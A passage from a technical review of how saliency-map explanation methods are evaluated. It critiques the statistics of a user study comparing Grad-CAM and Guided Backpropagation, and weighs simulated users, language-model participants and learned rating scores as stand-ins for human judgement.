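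As published, five of the 12 significant results have the expected sign and seven do not. Kares and colleagues conclude from this that most of the scores are inversely related to human understanding. Correcting the arrow gives both significant Sparseness results the expected sign. The count is then seven expected and five unexpected, which no longer supports the claim about most of the scores.

The correction also removes an apparent contradiction in the Guided Backpropagation results. The published reading implied that people did better with concentrated maps when concentration was measured by entropy, but worse when it was measured by Sparseness. Both scores now suggest that people made better estimates with concentrated maps. For Grad-CAM, both suggest the opposite, although only the entropy result is significant. If a score's relationship to human performance changes with the method,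 a developer cannot use it as a general substitute for human judgement.

### Twelve classes and 21 tests

These within-method results are much less certain than the asterisks suggest. About 55 people saw each method's maps, but they all saw the same 12 classes, so each model has only 12 different values of the score. The models allow for differences between participants but not between classes.

Some classes will produce large errors whatever the maps look like. Suppose everyone guesses that the network is right about 75% of the time. They are off by 5 points for a class on which its accuracy is 80%, and by 45 points for one on which it is 30%. Any score that is by chance unusual for the second class will then seem to predict how well people do, and adding participants will make this coincidence look more certain. Large differences between classes are plausible, since Müller found that an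 AI's accuracy strongly affected the results of user studies, while the choice of explanation had surprisingly little impact.

Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, describe the same problem in brain imaging, where many volunteers look at the same few faces or words. They simulated experiments with moderate differences between stimuli and compared the usual analysis with one that treats the stimuli as a random sample. Standardised effects in the second analysis were smaller by an average of 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. The study by Kares and colleagues, with 55 people per group and 12 classes, is close to the design with the 67% reduction.

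A rough calculation shows what this could do to the 21 tests. Let S be the share of the variation in people's errors that comes from the class, after allowing for differences between participants, and let n be the number of people in a group. For a score unrelated to people's errors, a model without a class effect understates the standard error by a factor of about

√(nS + 1 − S)

With n = 55 and S = 0.1, the factor is √6.4, or about 2.5. A result then counts as significant if it is just 0.8 true standard errors from zero, which happens by chance about 44% of the time instead of 5%. In 21 tests, that would produce about nine false positives, close to the 12 significant results in the study.

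The true value of S may be lower or higher, so this does not prove that the associations are false. It does show that the number of tests is not the main problem, because 21 sound tests of unrelated scores would yield only about one false positive at the usual 5% level. A random effect for class would be easy to add to the models. With so few classes, a correlation across them would have to reach about 0.58 to be significant.

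The comparison between methods has a milder form of this weakness. All three groups judged the same classes, so a class that is hard for everyone affects them equally. However, Kares and colleagues averaged each person's 12 errors before comparing the groups. Murayama, Sakaki and colleagues show that, in studies of how well people judge their own memory, such by-participant analyses produce too many false positives when they ignore random differences between items. Grad-CAM's lead of 2.2 points might come mainly from two or three classes whose objects suit a coarse map, and a different set of 12 classes might favour Guided Backpropagation.

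Correcting for just the two performance measures would also double the p-value from 0.03 to 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The statistical evidence that LIME did worse than Grad-CAM is stronger, but the same doubt about the classes applies.

### The photograph behind the map

Kares and colleagues showed Grad-CAM's maps over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's over a faint one, and Guided Backpropagation's with no photograph behind them. These are the usual ways to show each method, and the original photograph was placed directly above every map to reduce the difference. Still, people in the Grad-CAM group could see at once which part of the photograph a bright area covered, while the others had to match the map to the photograph above it by eye.

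Kares and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain Grad-CAM's result. They suggest the effect may be small, because participants did not trust or like any of the methods more than the others. This is weak evidence, because those ratings also didn't reflect the difference in people's accuracy estimates. Zhao and colleagues found that display choices affect how people judge the same Grad-CAM map. To separate the effect of the method from that of its presentation, a study could show one group Grad-CAM on a blank background and another group guided maps over the photograph.

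### The rule participants learned

The instructions may have mattered as much as the display. Participants read that a classifier is probably working well if its map highlights the animal's distinctive features, and may perform poorly if the map highlights something else. Before starting, they had to correctly answer several questions, including one that tested this rule by asking what it means if the background is highly important.

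The rule often works, but it fails when a classifier uses a reliable shortcut. If a network recognises ducks by the water and classifies 90% of duck pictures correctly, participants who followed the instructions would estimate its accuracy better from a map that outlined the duck than from a faithful map of the water. In such cases, plausible maps would score higher than faithful ones.

The rule could also explain why the energy pointing game was the only score associated with better estimates for both Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. If people gave high estimates when the map lay on the object, and the network was fairly accurate on most classes, maps that localised the object well would lead to smaller errors even if people learned nothing else about the network from them. The association might disappear if people were told only that bright areas mattered to the classifier.

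### Guided Backpropagation in an audit

Kares and colleagues suggest using Grad-CAM when people's understanding is the priority. They think Guided Backpropagation may be more appropriate for regulatory audits and safety-critical uses, where faithfulness matters most. But they note that other studies favour Grad-CAM on faithfulness and that the evidence is inconclusive.

The case for Guided Backpropagation is that it leads in two of the three faithfulness scores, Monotonicity and Deletion, but Deletion favours fine maps. More importantly, none of the seven scores could have revealed the method's best-documented fault, that its maps hardly depend on the layers that decide between classes, because each score either uses a map for only one class and one trained network or ignores the network.

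That fault is serious for an auditor. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its X-ray classifier diagnoses pneumonia partly from a text label in the corner of the scan. The label has sharp edges, so a guided map would probably show it whether or not it affected the diagnosis. The auditor might then reject a sound classifier, or learn to disregard the label and approve a classifier that relies on it. Grad-CAM would be more likely to respond to a change in the label's importance, although its coarse grid might miss a small label. Covering the label and recording how the diagnosis changes would be a more direct check than either map.

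Kares and colleagues recommend a structured description of each method, such as *Saliency Cards* (2022), to help people choose. The cards list sensitivity to the model as a separate property, so the auditor would see if a method lacked it. They also separate minimality, which is how few unnecessary features a map highlights, from perceptual correspondence, which is whether what people see in the map reflects the features' real importance. Guided Backpropagation's clean lines may do well on minimality but badly on perceptual correspondence, since viewers will naturally assume the classifier used a label that is drawn sharply in the map.

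## Replacing participants with simulated users and learned ratings

None of the seven automatic scores in the study by Kares and colleagues reproduced the order of people's results. Such scores describe the map and sometimes the classifier, but not the person who has to use the map. Two kinds of model can replace that person. A simulated user does the participant's task with the information the participant would get, so it predicts task performance. A learned rating comes from a model fitted to people's past judgements of maps, so it predicts preference, which often differs from task performance.

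### Training a model to do the participant's task

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, trained a separate simulated user for each kind of explanation. If the task is to predict a classifier's output, the simulated user learns from examples that each contain a data point, its explanation and the classifier's output. The simulated user's accuracy on new examples is the explanation's score. Another simulated user gets the data without explanations, as a control. If the explanation raises accuracy above the control's, it must contain information that helps with the task.

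Chen and colleagues tried this on three tasks, all with tables of numbers instead of pictures. In the first, the simulated user predicted a classifier's output for a person described by census data. In the second, it said whether a model's output would rise if one feature rose. In the third, it said whether a model's training data contained a fault, which was that missing ages had been filled in with the average age. The human results for the first task come from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. For each of the other two, Chen and colleagues recruited 80 online workers, 20 per condition, who answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions.

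| Task | Information supplied | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Say whether the output would rise | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detect faulty training data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
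| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

Anchors gives a rule that is enough to determine the prediction, SHAP divides the prediction among the features, and a GAM is a model simple enough to show each feature's effect directly.

The large gaps between explanations also appeared in people's results. LIME was far ahead on the second task for both people and the simulated user, and SHAP and GAM were ahead on the third. The small gaps did not match. On the second task, the simulated user did slightly better with SHAP than with GAM, and slightly better with GAM than with no explanation, while people's results ran in the opposite order, though none of the differences in people's results was significant. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using simulated users to choose which explanations to test in a user study, not to replace the study.

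### Information that people cannot extract

The simulated users were much more accurate than people, and not only because they saw more examples. On the second task, a simulated user with LIME reached 94.5% after 16 training examples, about as many as people had in practice.

Part of the difference is that a simulated user can do arithmetic that people won't do. SHAP values add up to the model's output, so a simulated user that learns to add them can predict the output almost perfectly. On the first task, one reached 99.3% accuracy. A person would have to notice the rule and then add up a long column of decimals. The LIME explanations on that task made the output even easier to predict, because they included the prediction of LIME's own linear model. When the simulated user was given only the feature weights, its accuracy fell from 100% to 96.3%.

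Suppose a program draws a map that is blank except for one corner pixel, whose brightness depends on the class the classifier chose. A simulated user could learn to read that pixel and predict every answer correctly, but people would see a blank map. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation when the model is wrong, would also score well with a simulated user. A high score shows that the information is in the map, but not that a person can find it or that the map is faithful.

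A low score is harder to interpret because the simulated user may have failed to learn. When Chen and colleagues replaced their neural network with a method based on decision trees, accuracy with LIME on the second task was 48% after 16 examples and 99.6% after 64, even though the explanations were equally informative.

Chen and colleagues' only test with saliency maps had a negative result. The simulated user had to detect whether an image classifier for dog breeds had learned from wrong labels. It was right 50% to 65% of the time when given the picture and a gradient or Integrated Gradients map, and over 95% of the time when given the picture and the predicted breed. This is unsurprising, because a user who can recognise a poodle can tell that the prediction "beagle" is wrong. The user study that inspired the test had found that people also relied on the prediction, except when the classifier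 used a shortcut. Chen and colleagues could not recreate the shortcut because the code was unavailable, so their test left out the case where maps usually help people most. It also left out Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation.

A simulated comparison of Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation could reuse the husky task from Colin and colleagues, in which the classifier relied on snow in the background. Every simulated user would need the photograph as well as the map, or Guided Backpropagation might score higher just by showing the animal's outline. The number of training examples would also matter. People studied only 15, but after 1,000 photographs labelled with the classifier's answers, a simulated user could probably learn the rule about snow without any map, and both methods would look useless.

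### Language models as participants

A large language model can act as a participant without special training because it can read the instructions. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) used seven such models to repeat a user study of two kinds of explanation. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, but some agreed with people more than others did. *ConSim* (2025) also uses language models, to test explanations built from concepts, and treats the results as an approximation that can justify a later study with people.

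The broadest test is *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, November 2026), which adapted five published user studies for 14 models that accept both text and images. The rank correlation between each model's results and the human results averaged 0.65, ranging from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. Two Claude models matched the human order perfectly on two of the studies but had a correlation of −0.5 on another, which tested whether explanations help people improve a classifier.

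These figures are encouraging but less precise than they look. Three of the five studies compared only three conditions, so two unrelated rankings would correlate positively half the time. The human ranking can also be uncertain. In a study of teaching, people's accuracy in the three conditions was 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%, and the published correlations don't account for uncertainty in that order.

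Kenny and colleagues also work out when a simulation must preserve the human order. Let h₁ and h₂ be people's average results with two explanations, and let e₁ and e₂ be the amounts by which the model's averages differ from them. The order is safe if

|e₁ − e₂| < |h₁ − h₂|

A language model's errors can be very different from people's and still rank two explanation methods correctly, provided the difference is similar for both methods. This would be hard to guarantee for Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, because their maps look so different that a model could easily read one better than the other. In the study by Kares and colleagues, people's errors were only 2.2 points smaller with Grad-CAM than with Guided Backpropagation. If a model's errors were 8 points smaller than people's with both methods, it would still put Grad-CAM first. If they were 8 points smaller with Grad-CAM and 11 with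 Guided Backpropagation, the order would reverse.

More runs don't solve this problem. Kenny and colleagues found that 100 runs recovered about 93% of the pairwise orderings in a model's full results, but those results come from the model rather than from people.

A model that is too good at the task is also a poor simulated user. In one study of text classification, the language models were so accurate without explanations that explanations could improve their answers only slightly. The same could happen if a model had to name the object in a photograph. The "saliency" condition in that study and its companion consisted of feature scores for text and tables, so the results provide little evidence of how well a language model reads a heat map.

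### Learning to predict people's ratings

Kazmierczak and colleagues instead trained a model on ratings they had collected. Their PASTA dataset covers 1,000 pictures from four collections, including indoor scenes and monuments. For each picture, they combined 20 methods with several classifiers to make 46 explanations, and had 21 of these explanations rated. Five annotators answered six questions about each one on a five-point scale, which gave 633,000 ratings. The annotators were all based in India and aged 19 to 37.

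The PASTA score predicts these ratings in four steps:

1. Draw the saliency map over the photograph as a heat map.
2. Convert the result into a list of numbers with the image encoder of a vision-language model, which has learned to match pictures with text.
3. Add the class that the classifier predicted.
4. Pass everything to a small network that outputs a rating.

Only the small network learns from the ratings. Its target is the most common of the five answers, and its training penalises errors in the ratings themselves and in their order. For a pair of explanations with true ratings m₁ and m₂ and predicted ratings p₁ and p₂, the penalty for a wrong order is

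max(0, −(p₁ − p₂)(m₁ − m₂))

In an example where people rated two maps 4 and 2, the penalty is 0.5 × 2 = 1 if the network predicts 2.5 and 3. If it predicts 3 and 2.5, the order is right and the penalty is 0.

Kazmierczak and colleagues tested the score on pictures and explanations that it had not seen in training. The table shows rank correlations with the most common human answer, using the encoder SigLIP:

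| Question | PASTA score | A single annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Does it match how I would explain the class? | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Can it be trusted? | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Is it easy to understand? | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Would people of any background understand it? | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| How much did it change after a light alteration of the picture? | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| How much did it change after a strong one? | 0.20 | 0.79 |

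The score predicts answers to the first two questions moderately well and answers to the rest poorly. The comparison slightly favours the annotators, because each annotator's own answer helped decide which answer was most common. But the test was also easier than it sounds, because each pair of method and classifier seems to have counted as a separate method. The score could therefore have been trained on Grad-CAM maps from one classifier and tested on Grad-CAM maps from another.

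The choice of classifier matters to the ratings themselves. These are the average answers to the first question:

| Classifier | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.22 | 2.51 |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 2.63 | 3.00 |
| CLIP, a vision-language model | 2.40 | 2.75 |

Annotators preferred Grad-CAM on the convolutional network and LIME on the other two networks, so a rating learned from one type of network could rank the methods wrongly on another.

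### The learned score on Guided Backpropagation

No annotator rated a Guided Backpropagation map. Kazmierczak and colleagues applied the finished score to the method afterwards and compared the result with an older benchmark, the Human Saliency Imitator, a model that imitates the regions people mark as important:

| Method | Distance from imitated human map (lower is better) | PASTA score (higher is better) |
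|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.442 | 3.113 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.703 | 3.150 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.890 | 1.846 |

They call the two rankings consistent, although RISE and Grad-CAM swap places. Both measures rank Guided Backpropagation last, but two unrelated rankings of three methods would agree on last place a third of the time. Both measures also imitate people, so their agreement does not show that people would agree with them.

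The available human ratings suggest a much smaller difference: in the study by Kares and colleagues, satisfaction with the two methods differed by less than 0.1 points, whereas the PASTA scores differ by 1.3. The study designs may partly explain this gap, because the two studies asked different questions and each of Kares and colleagues' participants saw only one method, so they could not compare the two. But the PASTA scores for guided maps may also be too low because these maps look unlike the heat maps used to train the score. Showing guided maps to the original annotators would show whether this is the case.

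### Rewarding plausible maps

The PASTA score uses no information about the classifier except the class it predicted. Suppose one classifier recognises a husky by its face and another by the snow, but the same saliency map, highlighting the face, is given for both. Both maps get the same score, although the map is wrong for the classifier that relies on snow. Of the questions put to annotators, the score best predicts their answers to the one about whether an explanation matches their own, which is almost a definition of plausibility.

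Kazmierczak and colleagues showed what happens when a method pursues this score. RISE weights each of its random masks by the class probability. They replaced that weight with

λ × PASTA score + (1 − λ) × class probability

The maps seemed to locate objects slightly better when each term had some weight. With λ = 1, which ignores the class probability, the maps highlighted regions that had no basis in the classifier and left out others. The score also favoured large highlighted areas, so it would penalise the thin lines of Guided Backpropagation regardless of what the classifier had used.

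A milder use of the score, picking the best-scoring map for each picture from a range of methods, did not measurably reduce faithfulness. The chosen maps averaged 0.063 for faithfulness on a removal test, compared with 0.058 for all the maps. This is reassuring only to the extent that the removal test measures faithfulness reliably.

### Language models as raters

A language model can also rate explanations without training on human ratings, but the evidence so far on how well it matches human judgement is mixed. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) found significant differences between the ratings of language models and people for explanations of a flower classifier, and concluded that the models could not yet replace human judges. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations of models that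 use tabular data, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with those of 48 people. Those people rated six explanations of a single case about a telephone customer, so the correlation covers a narrow range of material.

GPT-5.4 was much less successful at judging faithfulness. Its faithfulness ratings had a correlation of −0.13 with the results of a test that removes the top-ranked features. They had a correlation of 0.75 with how stable the feature rankings were under small changes to the data, although Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note that this may partly reflect a general difference between SHAP and LIME. The prompt also named the method behind each explanation, so the ratings may partly reflect SHAP's reputation. The same risk applies to saliency maps, since a model trained on text about randomisation tests may give lower ratings to anything labelled Guided Backpropagation.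 Leaving out the name would help, but a model might still recognise the method from how its maps look.

### Checking a stand-in against people

Simulated users and learned ratings both need new human results whenever the method or task changes. A proper test of a learned rating would leave a whole family of methods out of training, such as every variant of Grad-CAM, and then collect human ratings for that family. A simulated user can be tested by checking whether it reproduces the results of a user study that played no part in its design. The husky task would be an easy place to start, because human results for Grad-CAM already exist. There are none for Guided Backpropagation, so comparing the two methods would still require new participants.
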